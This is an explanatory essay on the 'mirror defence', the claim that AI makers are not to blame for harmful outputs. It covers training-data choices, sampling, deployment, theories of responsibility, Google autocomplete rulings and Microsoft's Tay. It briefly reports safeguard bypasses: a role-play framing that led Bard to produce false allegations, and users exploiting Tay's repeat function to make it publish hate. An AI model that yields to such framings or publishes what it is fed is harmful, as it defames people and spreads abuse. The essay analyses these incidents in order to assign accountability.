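# The mirror defence: who is held responsible for harmful AI outputs

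## How an AI output is produced, and who decides what at each stage

The mirror defence is the claim that the maker of an AI model is not to blame for a harmful output because the model only reflects its training data, society, or the user who asked. The phrase is descriptive and has no legal standing. People have made the claim about search suggestions, image generators and chatbots. Critics usually answer that the company made its own choices that shaped the output, so it helps to know what those choices are before looking at any particular case.

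The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to the public in a product. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a shop whose customer-service bot runs on another firm's model is only a deployer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into six stages: collecting and curating data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a product, release, and monitoring afterwards. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies may carry them out.

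### Choosing the data

Most of the text used to train a language model comes from the web, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. Many developers disclose little about how they select it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes everything about its Olmo 3 models, so they are a good example of how the selection works.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe starting from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Their first filters removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols. They also removed everything not in English, so the finished model does not reflect the web in other languages. Together, these filters removed 84.6% of the collection. Deleting duplicates then cut the remainder by three quarters, to 9.7 billion documents.

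The team then chose how heavily to weight each kind of text. Computer code made up about 1.5% of the cleaned pool but 6.9% of the text that the model trained on. Web pages about mathematics went from about 0.4% to 2.6%, while ordinary web pages fell from 87% to 76%. A program also scored each web page for quality, measured by its resemblance to examples that the team had picked, including plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations. An illustrative weighting curve from Ettinger and colleagues drops the bottom 40% of pages and repeats the top 5% seven times.

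To choose the proportions of topics and sources, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes, scored them on a set of test tasks, and calculated which mix should do best. When they used tests that stressed mathematics or coding instead, the best mix changed, so the proportions depend on what the developer wants the model to be good at. Sometimes that aim is explicit. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) took an existing recipe with a 5% share for other languages, gave that share to German alone, and raised it to 7.2% in the first phase of training and 15.3% in the second.

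The developer makes all these decisions and knows the exact proportions, but it can't know the contents page by page. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, note that a model performs best with orders of magnitude more text than people can curate by hand. A developer can still know what kinds of text are likely to be included. For example, C4, a popular training collection, includes text from a website that encourages self-harm. The effect of a given mix is harder to foresee, because small trials are an imperfect guide to the full-sized model. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) examines why such experiments fail to scale and how to fix them.

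### Pretraining, and an example with ten documents

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across the whole collection of data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The result is a base model. It is not a compressed copy of the data, as a small invented example shows.

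Suppose a model is trained on ten documents, each a reply to someone's business plan. Six contain the sentence "Your plan looks risky" and four contain "Your plan looks promising". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that training picks the probabilities that make the training text as likely as possible. If p is the probability the model gives to "risky" after "Your plan looks", the likelihood of the ten documents is p⁶ × (1 − p)⁴. This is largest at p = 0.6, so the model learns the same 60-to-40 split as the data.

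Now suppose that the four "promising" documents come from a business magazine that scores well on the quality filter, and the developer repeats each of them three times. The training data then contains "promising" twelve times and "risky" six times, so the model learns to favour "promising" by 67 to 33. The majority has switched from "risky" to "promising" even though the ten documents are the same. Counting each document once is also a weighting, though it needs no explanation.

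Once a model has assigned probabilities to the possible next words, a rule has to pick one, a step engineers call decoding. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as taking the single most probable token every time. Under that rule, the model with the 60 to 40 split writes "risky" in every reply, so its outputs split 100 to 0. Aboulalaâ makes the general point with a word that is correct in 45% of contexts, noting that always writing it "over-represents it". Researchers call it bias amplification when outputs are more skewed than the data, and they have measured it in image models.

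The alternative is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which keeps the split at 60 to 40 over many replies. A setting called temperature allows results between the two. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and values close to 0 approach greedy decoding. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports using 0.6 in its web interface, which would turn 60 to 40 into 66 to 34. Chat products generally sample, so the 100 to 0 split that greedy decoding produces is an unusual extreme. Outsiders often don't know how close a given product comes to it. According to Aboulalaâ, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose the settings in those products.

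A base model is also more than a copy because it can generalize to new contexts. A table of frequencies from the ten documents would give every sentence about a floating bakery probability zero, because no document mentions one. A language model represents similar contexts by similar numbers, so what it learned from one plan carries over to plans that nobody has described. For the same reason, it can produce statements that appear nowhere in its data. In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 produced the false claim that Mark Lemley, a law professor, was liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, and Henderson and colleagues, who include Lemley, suggest that this association may have been enough to produce the claim.

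The training objective measures how well a base model predicts what text is likely to come next, without checking whether that text is true. A developer can therefore know in advance that the model will produce some false statements, but not which ones or about whom.

### Post-training and the reward signal

A base model continues text rather than answering. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had post-training, produced two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of both his terms.

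Post-training covers all the later training that shapes how a model behaves. The classic recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022, has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample questions, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them.
2. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer uses these ratings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
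3. The main model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The score in the third step is the reward signal. For mathematics and code, a developer can often replace the raters with an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

The same ten documents show what a reward does to the probabilities. Suppose the raters tend to prefer encouragement, and the reward model has learned to give 1 point to "promising" and 0 to "risky". The standard method also charges the model for drifting away from where it started. Aboulalaâ gives the solution: the new probability of an answer is proportional to

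old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets how heavy the charge is. Start from the equal weighting, 60 to 40 for "risky", and take β = 1. "Promising" gets 0.4 × 2.72, or about 1.09, against 0.6 for "risky". After rescaling, that is 64 to 36 in favour of "promising". Halve β, so that drifting is cheaper, and it becomes 83 to 17. Add greedy decoding and every reply is "Your plan looks promising", from a collection in which most of the documents had the opposite. (Real rewards go to whole answers and not to single words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

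A reward still multiplies the probability that the base model already gave a response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the effect as tilting the starting model towards high-reward responses. A response that starts out extremely unlikely needs a very large reward to become common, so the base model's training data still matter after post-training.

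The developer decides what counts as a good answer. It writes the guidelines and hires the contractors who write and rate answers, which Henderson and colleagues say brings the model more in line with "the company's editorial priorities or values". Raters have some discretion within the guidelines. The developer knows what it asked for and can test the model before release, but it can't predict the model's behaviour from the instructions. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy" for what people want, and warns that a model trained too hard on it goes wrong. Ettinger and colleagues say the theory of post-training is less developed than the theory of pretraining, so they ran each stage several times and compared the results.

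### What the deployer adds

By this point there is a model but no product. The deployer, which may be the same company, now puts several things around it.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer gives the model, usually out of the user's sight. It can set the tone of replies and list tasks to refuse, and the deployer can change it by editing a text file, without retraining the model. The deployer knows exactly what the prompt says but is less certain how the model will act on it, and users can often persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Some products also reword the user's request before passing it on. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, an opinion piece on the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, calls this practice shadow prompting. He writes that it is done to get a better result or to filter out illegal material,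 and it means the user may receive a picture made from words they never wrote.

Many chatbots also search the web. The software runs a query and copies text from some of the results into the model's input, and the model generates an answer from that text and what it learned in training. The deployer chooses the search engine and the rules for using it, but other people write the pages, and some write them to manipulate chatbots. Even a good source doesn't guarantee a good answer. Henderson and colleagues cite a 2023 test of search engines with generated answers, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Current systems may well do better. The problem is older than chatbots. Google once answered a search about what to do when someone has a seizure by accurately quoting a web page's list of things *not* to do.

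Safeguards are measures that limit what a product will do, such as filters, refusal rules and age checks. Some are refusals the model learned in post-training. Others are separate programs that check the request before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. When a detector flags a sexual image, for example, the product can cover it with a warning label, keep it off a public feed, or withhold it from the user entirely. The company decides which of these happens.

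Deployers can test safeguards before release, but they know the tests will miss some failures. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard declined to answer when asked what Peter Henderson was accused of. When the question began with "Be a great private investigator", Bard produced detailed and false allegations of academic misconduct. Such attacks have since become harder, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict what happens in real use. Tightening a safeguard can also make a model less informative. A deployer that worried only about defamation could train its model to produce only praise, and the model would then leave out true and important facts about people who did harm.

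### The prompt, and where the answer goes

The user chooses what to ask, and this strongly affects the output, because training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful but also more likely to follow harmful ones. A user who requests a specific harmful thing has a fair idea of what may come back, while one who asks an ordinary question mostly doesn't. They can't see the system prompt or the sampling settings, and random sampling can produce different answers to the same question.

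Product design also affects who else sees the output. Most tools return it to the user, who may or may not post it. Grok, xAI's chatbot, also works inside the social network X, where it publishes its generated images directly, as Salvaggio points out. The deployer knows about this design decision before anyone uses the tool.

After release, companies collect feedback and usage data and then change the system prompt, the filters or the model, so a deployer can learn from use what no test had shown. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies. Anyone who downloads one can remove safeguards and run the model where the developer can't monitor it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models, partly because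 companies have trade secrets to protect. In either case, outsiders trying to trace a harmful answer back to a filter, a rating guideline or a line in a system prompt usually have to rely on what the company chooses to disclose.

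## The argument that models only reflect society, and the theories of responsibility it meets

People who use the mirror defence rarely state it in full, and a phrase like "it only reflects society" can stand for several different arguments. In each, the harmful part of an output comes from a different source, so rebutting one may not rebut the others.

### Three versions of the defence

The most common version is about the data:

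1. A model reproduces patterns in its training data.
2. Those patterns come from society, and the developer did not create them.
3. Nobody is to blame for accurately reproducing patterns that other people created.
4. So the developer is not to blame when the model reproduces a harmful one.

The argument has some merit. Nobody blames a statistics office for reporting that women earn less than men, and an office that adjusted the figures to look fairer would make the problem harder to see. Silk (2024), in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*, applies similar reasoning to pictures of chief executives. Women run about 10% of Fortune 500 companies, so a tool that showed a much higher share could hide the imbalance. When an algorithm doesn't produce a female chief executive, Silk writes, "it simply reflects what it sees". The developer's case is also helped by the amount of training data, which is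 so large that nobody at the company read most of it, let alone endorsed it.

Another version is about the request:

1. The output would not exist if the user had not asked for it.
2. The user chose what to ask for and what to do with the answer.
3. People who ask for something harmful are responsible for what they get.
4. So the blame belongs to the user and not to the maker.

The mirror defence is most convincing when the user has worked to get the harmful output. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, give the example of a request for an "objective analysis demonstrating why stricter migration controls improve social cohesion". The user has chosen the conclusion in advance, and deceives people by presenting the result as neutral. Other users disguise requests as research or role-play to get past a model's refusals. Often only the user knows what the text is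 for.

The remaining version is about tools:

1. The maker supplied a general-purpose tool that favours no particular use.
2. The maker of such a tool is not to blame for what other people do with it.
3. So the maker is not to blame for a harmful output.

A model that can write a phishing email can also write a bank's warning about phishing, with a sample email included. The model's maker often can't tell which of these the model is doing. If the maker were responsible for every use, it would have to refuse a lot of legitimate work or monitor its customers closely. Defenders of Grok's image tool made this kind of argument when they compared it to a pen.

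It is hard to apply all three versions to the same output. The data version explains the harm by what the model learned, while the tool version assumes the model contributes nothing of its own. The request version is weakest in the cases the data version explains best, such as when someone asks for an ordinary reference letter and gets a sexist one, because they didn't ask for the sexism.

### Would a correction impose the developer's values?

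An obvious reply is that the developer should correct what the model reflects. Defenders answer that any correction would impose the developer's own values on everyone else. This worry is reasonable, because a few unelected companies would be deciding how the world looks to their users, and they can do it badly. In 2024, for example, users who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of Nazi soldiers in 1943 got multi-ethnic people in Nazi uniforms.

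In *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?*, Xiang (2024) answers that the uncorrected model is often wrong too. One healthcare algorithm used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Black patients had received less care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their risk. Correcting that error makes the model more accurate about who is ill.

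Xiang also separates prediction from decision. A model that predicts who will be re-arrested becomes more accurate by reflecting biased policing, because biased policing affects who gets arrested. But a judge deciding on bail needs to know who is likely to commit a crime. Xiang thinks many of the harms come from using a prediction as if it were a decision.

Pictures of chief executives are harder, because the request has no single correct answer. Showing women 10% of the time matches the Fortune 500, showing them half the time matches the population, and showing a man every time matches the most probable case. The developer has to release some version of the model, and the uncorrected version is one of the options. Silk, who worries about over-correction, also accepts that choosing how far to correct carries moral risk. The claim about values is a good reason for developers to be open about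 their corrections and to leave historical scenes alone. It is awkward as a defence, because a developer that says it *should not* change an output has admitted that it could.

Companies that try to reduce bias in AI models sometimes take on legal risk. In 2018 IBM released a dataset of diverse faces, taken from Flickr photographs, so that researchers could check their models for bias. IBM then faced a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law for using people's faces without proper consent, and it withdrew the dataset. Xiang notes that other Flickr datasets stayed online and drew no lawsuits. She also warns that US Supreme Court rulings against race-conscious university admissions could make some methods of reducing bias unlawful.

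### Using the mirror to ask more of developers

Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, also calls AI a mirror, but her conclusion is nearly the opposite of the defence's. "AI is our own creation, which sets a stronger moral requirement", she writes, and people have more control over models than over society. Collecting a globally diverse set of faces is very hard, but easier than changing how billions of people recognize each other.

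The philosopher Shannon Vallor develops the metaphor in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024). *Shannon Vallor’s The AI Mirror* quotes a passage in which mirrors "also magnify, occlude, and distort what is captured in their frame". In an interview with Gordon (*The AI Mirror*, 2024), she compares the algorithm to a mirror's coating. A manufacturer picks a coating to get a certain reflection, and a developer likewise decides what a model will amplify, shrink or leave out. "There is no neutral algorithm," she says. She compares the training data to the light that reaches the glass. The data leave out much of humanity because they overrepresent men, English speakers and people who got online early.

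This weakens two premises of the data version. The "society" in the second premise is a selection made partly by the developer, as when the Olmo 3 team dropped every page not in English. The word "accurately" in the third premise is also doubtful. Vallor gives the example of a hiring tool that Amazon built in the hope of avoiding its recruiters' biases. Amazon scrapped the tool, which had learned from the company's past decisions and marked down a CV for mentioning the presidency of a *women's* chess club, though that ought to count in an engineer's favour. Vallor adds that algorithms can strengthen such patterns as well as repeat them.

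Vallor also told New Humanist (2024) that AI mirrors "don't reason or understand at all". That claim has become harder to defend, but the point about coatings doesn't depend on it. In *The AI Mirror*, a review of the book, Smith and Bakiner (2025) identify a more serious limit, which is that Vallor offers little guidance on governance. The metaphor shows that somebody chose the coating, but not which company should be held responsible for a given output, or for how much of it.

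### From cause to blame

Suppose a harmful pattern really did come from the data. It still takes another step to conclude that the developer isn't responsible. (Legal liability has its own tests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse it with responsibility.)

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, about a captain who gets drunk and wrecks a ship, to explain why causing harm is not enough for blame. The captain is morally responsible if the ship's safety was the captain's job, the drinking is a key part of the explanation of the wreck, and the captain was capable of acting otherwise and had access to the relevant facts. A captain whose drinking came from extreme clinical anxiety might have caused the wreck without being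 fully to blame for it.

Training data can cause a harmful output, but they can't be to blame for it, any more than a bullet can (a comparison that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used for computers). One cause also doesn't cancel another. Rocks may help explain a shipwreck, but so may the captain's drunkenness. To get from "the data caused it" to "the developer is not responsible", the defence needs a further premise, such as that the developer could not have changed the result or could not have known about it. Either may be true in a particular case, but someone has to show that it is.

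### Too many people to blame, or nobody

Such showings are difficult partly because of what Nissenbaum in 1996 called the problem of many hands. Software comes from organizations in which no single person makes all the decisions, and it depends on other people's code and hardware. The person who acted just before the harm often did not make the important choice. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that machine learning has made this worse, because companies now reuse whole trained models. If a reused model causes harm, its maker can blame the company that applied it to the wrong task, and that company can blame the maker for never saying what the model was for. Even so, they call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier".

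Cooper and colleagues also show how easily no one is held responsible for an error that was expected. Imagine a tumour detector that is 94% accurate. If it misses no more than the promised share of tumours, its engineers can say it is performing as designed, and if it misses more, they can call the excess a bug. Neither answer helps a patient whose tumour it missed, and people decided that 94% was good enough. The mirror defence can work in the same way when it blames the data, by treating bias as an expected error. But Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers on algorithmic fairness, who mostly blamed skewed data, treated it as a problem to solve and developed training methods that could cope with it.

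Germani and Spitale, writing about chatbots, divide responsibility among developers, institutions, users and societies according to the influence each has. They stress that sharing responsibility does not dilute it.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap, in which there is no one to hold responsible, rather than too many candidates as in the problem of many hands. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) sets out his argument. Learning machines act without close supervision and adapt in ways nobody can fully predict, even when they work as intended. It would be unfair to blame the manufacturer or operator for a harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. Blaming the machine makes no sense either, because it isn't a moral agent. But holding no one responsible offends most people's sense of justice.

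The usual objection, from Himmelreich and Johnson among others, is that whoever deployed the machine knew it was unpredictable and used it anyway. Tigard's work contains the counterargument that, as such systems become safer and more useful overall, refusing to use them also harms people. Tigard nonetheless doubts that unpredictability removes responsibility, since people are already held responsible when their dogs bite. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that every supposed responsibility gap is either a many-hands problem or a case of group responsibility.

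Vallor and Vierkant think the debate puts too much weight on knowledge and control, because people often lack both over their own decisions. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may never find out why, but she still has to face the patient, with her reputation and career at stake. If an automated system misses it, the people behind the system are scattered across teams and companies, and perhaps none of them has to face anyone. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap. It seems to be a real danger with chatbots, but it is a reason to make someone answer to the people harmed, as the doctor must, rather than to excuse the company.

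Matthias's argument fits the mirror defence poorly because it depends on the output being unpredictable. Prejudice in web text is well known, so a developer that explains a sexist output by saying that society is sexist has given the reason it could have predicted the output. ChatGPT's false claim about Mark Lemley is closer to a real responsibility gap, since nobody at OpenAI could have predicted it.

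### Blame that lands in the wrong place

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, this person, usually the one nearest the machine, absorbs blame and protects the system and its makers. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar pattern, the "human user as scapegoat", in which a company says that the user misused the product when the interface or instructions were unclear or misleading. They cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

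The request version of the mirror defence can also make a chatbot's user a crumple zone. The user is the nearest person, typed the last words before the output, and usually can't see the system prompt. But some users have plenty of control, and it's fair to blame someone who spends an evening finding a way round a model's refusals.

Rubel and colleagues look at the same problem from the company's side. Their term is agency laundering, and an agent (a person or an organization) does it when five conditions hold:

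1. The agent is morally responsible for some area.
2. The agent gives something else, such as a process or another person, a part in causing what happens there.
3. The agent presents that thing as neutral, reliable or otherwise morally respectable.
4. This hides how far the agent caused the result.
5. The agent therefore fails to account properly for events it is responsible for.

Rubel and colleagues give the example of a head of department who wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee of people already known to want the same, and then says that the committee decided. In a 2017 case closer to AI models, the news organization ProPublica found that Facebook's system would let it aim an advertisement at a category called "Jew hater", with more than 2,200 members, and even suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories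 from what users typed in their profiles. That was the mirror defence, and Rubel and colleagues count it as a clear case of laundering. Users did type the words, but Facebook had built the system that turned them into a product for advertisers.

The fifth condition leaves room for honest delegation. If the head of department sets up a committee out of a real belief in democratic government, there is no laundering, even if the subject still disappears. Similarly, a developer can truthfully say that an output came from the data. Outsiders can check such a statement for Olmo 3 because its filters and proportions are public. A developer that keeps these secret and calls its model a mirror is much closer to the head with the hand-picked committee.

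### Three questions and a reference letter

Most of these disputes depend on two conditions for responsibility, which *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* sets out in a discussion of medical AI. An agent must have some power to influence the outcome, and must know certain things or reasonably be expected to know them. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates both conditions with a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drove carefully, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. Applying the conditions to a harmful AI output means asking which change would have prevented it, who could have made that change, and who could have foreseen the need for it.

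Suppose a software firm sells a tool that writes reference letters using another company's model. A manager enters the same notes for two employees, Daniel and Maria: five years in the job, good with data, met every target. The tool describes Daniel as brilliant and Maria as diligent, and Maria loses a job to someone with a more glowing letter.

Suppose the letters in the training data used "brilliant" rather than "diligent" for 55% of men and 45% of women with similar records, and the model learned this exactly. If the tool samples at a temperature of 1, the gap stays at 10 points. But the firm has set the temperature to 0.5 to make its letters more consistent. This squares each probability and then rescales the results, so about 60% of men and 40% of women are called "brilliant". The gap is now 20 points, only half of which came from society.

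Several changes would have helped. The people who wrote the old letters could have been fairer, but it's too late for that. The model's developer could have rebalanced the data, or used post-training to reward letters that stick to the notes. The firm could have raised the temperature, which would have halved the gap. Better still, it could have replaced names and pronouns with placeholders before the notes reached the model and put them back afterwards. The model would then have received identical input for Daniel and Maria, so any difference between their letters would have been due to chance. Placeholders would not hide other clues to gender, though, such as a mention of a women's chess club. The manager could have edited the letter before signing it. Closing the product would also have prevented the harm, so the drawbacks of each change have to count as well.

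These people differ more in what they could foresee. A manager who writes a few letters a year would hardly notice anything, because "diligent" looks like praise. The firm could generate 1,000 letters for each name from the same notes and count the word "brilliant". It would find about 600 uses for Daniel and 400 for Maria. The developer could run the same test, and Amazon's tool had already shown that models pick up this kind of pattern. If the firm never looked, its ignorance is a poor excuse. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* calls this a "benighting act", the philosopher Holly Smith's term for an act by which people culpably leave themselves ignorant.

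On these facts the firm is the most responsible, because it could easily have tested for the problem and fixed it. The developer shares the responsibility, and its share would be larger if it had found the gap in its own tests and not told the firm. If the manager had typed "make her sound sweet and not too ambitious", more of the responsibility would fall on the manager, who knew what the words meant, and placeholders would not have helped.

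The answers also change with time. Before anyone complained, a small firm might honestly say it had never thought of comparing letters, but it can't say that about the next letter once Maria has sent it the two side by side.

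## Google autocomplete and Microsoft's Tay: early cases of blaming users

Companies used the mirror defence well before modern chatbots. Google used it for autocomplete, which suggests searches as the user types, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected the central part of the defence in 2013. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from people on Twitter. When Tay began to praise Hitler, Microsoft blamed some of those people.

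### Where the suggestions came from

Google explained in 2018 that autocomplete suggests common and trending searches that match the letters typed so far, taking into account the user's location and earlier searches. For example, typing "san f" brings up "san francisco weather". Because the suggestions come from searches people typed and nobody at Google writes them, autocomplete is one of the best cases for the data version of the mirror defence.

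Google still decides what to count and how to weigh it. In *Responsible epistemic technologies*, Miller and Record list some likely factors besides the number of searches, such as how often people click through and how many web pages contain the term. These were informed guesses, because outsiders couldn't see the formula.

The suggestions also change what people search for. Der Spiegel's *Google Autocomplete* (2012) gave the example of Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president. She was falsely rumoured to have been a prostitute, and Google suggested "prostitute" and "escort" after her name. Someone who had never heard the rumour would see the word and probably click on it, which made the suggestion more likely to appear for the next person.

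Miller and Record write that autocomplete may work "more like a rumor mill than a reference librarian". A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people a day search for a man's name and 10 of them add "fraud". Autocomplete then shows the word to everyone, and 5% of the other 990 click on it out of curiosity. The daily count rises from 10 to about 60, and most of the searches Google now counts come from its own suggestion.

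Even an exact record of searches can give a false picture of the world. Miller and Record cite a study which found that American parents were 2.5 times as likely to search "Is my son gifted?" as to ask the same about a daughter, and twice as likely to ask whether a daughter was overweight as whether a son was. But girls were 11% more likely than boys to be in a gifted programme, and boys were 9% more likely than girls to be overweight. The searches reflect what parents worry about, and autocomplete then suggests the same worries to parents who didn't have them.

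A small group can also produce a suggestion on purpose. In an Israeli defamation case against Google, the plaintiff's lawyers got autocomplete to add "takes chocolate milk" to the judge's name, and said they could just as easily have made it add "takes bribe".

### The ruling of 14 May 2013

When Wulff sued, a Google spokesman told Der Spiegel that the terms "reflect the actual search terms of all users". *Google don't complete* (Wünsch, 2013) reports that Google had already used this argument in court to defeat complaints from German companies whose names brought up words like "fraud".

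The case that reached the BGH (VI ZR 269/12) began in May 2010. The plaintiff, called R.S. in BGH's *Google “Autocomplete”* (2013), had founded a company selling food supplements and cosmetics. He found that typing his name into google.de brought up "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud), and he denied any connection with either. A court granted him an interim injunction, and the suggestions stopped appearing after it reached Google's contact in Germany. Google would not accept the injunction as final, so R.S. and his company sued for a permanent order and their legal costs. R.S. also asked for compensation.

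Two courts in Cologne found for Google. The appeal court's reasoning was close to the mirror defence. In its view, readers could learn from the suggestions only that earlier users had typed those words together, or that the words appeared in linked pages. Because this was true, the court concluded, R.S. had to tolerate the suggestions.

The BGH read the suggestions differently. It reasoned that people expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed, or at least think it might. Google designs the feature to offer such suggestions because they attract users and give its business customers a larger audience. A reader would therefore take "R.S. fraud" to mean that the man had a real connection to fraud. For the purposes of the appeal, the court had to assume that he had none.

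The court also held that the suggestions were Google's own content. Users had typed the searches, but Google's program had analysed them, combined the words and offered the result to the public. Google therefore could not claim the limits on liability that German law gives to services that only pass on or store other people's information.

Google was not liable for every harmful suggestion, however. The court said that building the software was a legitimate business activity, and that defamatory combinations arose only when users behaved in certain ways. Google could be blamed for failing to take adequate precautions. The BGH did not require it to check all suggestions in advance, because that would make the feature impossible or unreasonably difficult to run. But it thought filters might be necessary and feasible for some subjects, such as child pornography. In general, the duty to check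 begins when the operator learns of a violation. Once someone reports an unlawful suggestion about themselves, the operator must prevent such violations in future.

The BGH then sent the case back to the appeal court in Cologne to decide whether Google had breached this duty, so R.S. had not yet won. The Register's *Oi, Google! Stop LIBELLING us Germans, fix your autocomplete* (2013) reported Google's argument that it should not be liable for terms that algorithms predicted "based on searches from previous users, not by Google itself". Its German spokesman told the press he did not understand why Google should be responsible for "the search terms used by its users". But the court had not held Google responsible for what users typed. Anyone could still type "R.S. fraud" and read the results, because the order R.S. wanted would only stop Google from suggesting such searches to people who had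 typed his name.

Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 2016) likewise held that autocomplete suggestions are the search engine's own content, and ruled that the operator is responsible for the algorithm it developed.

### What Google could have foreseen and prevented

Miller and Record ask which of the parties could have prevented such harm, and they start with the searchers. Someone who types a rumour into a search box may not believe it, and may be trying to find out whether it is false. One search has a tiny effect, and the person can't see or control what it does to other people's suggestions. Searchers as a group have no organisation that could decide anything, except when they coordinate to manipulate the results. Miller and Record also doubt that an algorithm alone can judge which suggestions are harmful, because that depends on context. (Current language models are much better at this than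 the software they had in mind.)

The remaining candidate for responsibility is Google. It already refused to complete searches related to pornography, violence, hate speech and copyright infringement, and in 2013 it removed "die" as a completion of "autistic people should". Miller and Record call such blacklists "a tacit admission" that programmers can correct the results. The R.S. case is further evidence that they can, since the two suggestions disappeared after the injunction.

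It is harder to judge whether Google could have foreseen the harm. It could not have known in advance about a rumour concerning one supplement seller, and the court's rule about notice fits that well. But by 2012 Google knew that autocomplete produced this kind of suggestion, because people kept suing over it. A general remedy was also possible. Google had once said it only reflected its users, but in 2016 it wrote that it had changed the algorithm "a while ago" to avoid completing people's names with offensive or disparaging terms. In 2018 it said of inappropriate predictions, "It's our job to reduce these as much as possible."

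A filter of this kind would probably have caught "fraud". "Scientology" is harder to filter, because it is a reasonable suggestion after the name of a Scientologist. A strict filter also hides true information, such as a real conviction for fraud, though people can still search for it. The BGH was therefore right that a filter can't prevent every violation, but a duty that starts only with a complaint leaves people unprotected until they complain. Google was best placed to reduce the number of violations, and its own filter suggests it could have done so at a reasonable cost.

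### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. The company wanted to research how people converse. Tay used technology from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly on Chinese social media. A staff that included improvisational comedians helped write Tay's material. Its tagline was "The more you talk the smarter Tay gets."

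Within a day Tay had tweeted that Hitler was right and that the Holocaust was "made up", and had insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer who was already a target of online harassment. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) reports that Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours. The company brought it back on 30 March and quickly removed it again.

Some of the worst tweets came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to. One user had it recite the white supremacist slogan the "fourteen words". People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of their conversations with Tay and explained how to use the function. When Tay repeated a message, the user supplied the words and Microsoft's product published them under Tay's name, so the request version of the mirror defence fits reasonably well.

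Tay also gave offensive replies that nobody had dictated. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) explained that Microsoft had designed Tay to pick up language from the tweets people sent it. Many people were sending it racist ones. The data version of the defence fits these replies better, but Microsoft had decided to let strangers supply the data and to have Tay use it immediately in public. Neowin's *Microsoft* noted that people often shared the repeated tweets without their context. A screenshot alone therefore doesn't show whether Tay had learned a sentence or copied it.

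In its first statement, on 24 March, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". The next day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published a fuller apology. He again described a coordinated attack, which had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and said Microsoft had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot. But he also accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

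The two parts of the apology are compatible, since users can attack a product that its maker should have protected better. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016), who works on AI ethics, thought that Microsoft should have known better but gave it credit for owning the mistake. She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots who had insisted that anyone who held him responsible for them didn't understand agency. Still, Lee accepted responsibility for a failure of foresight, which is less than accepting it for releasing a bot that could publish anything it learned unchecked.

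### Victim or threat

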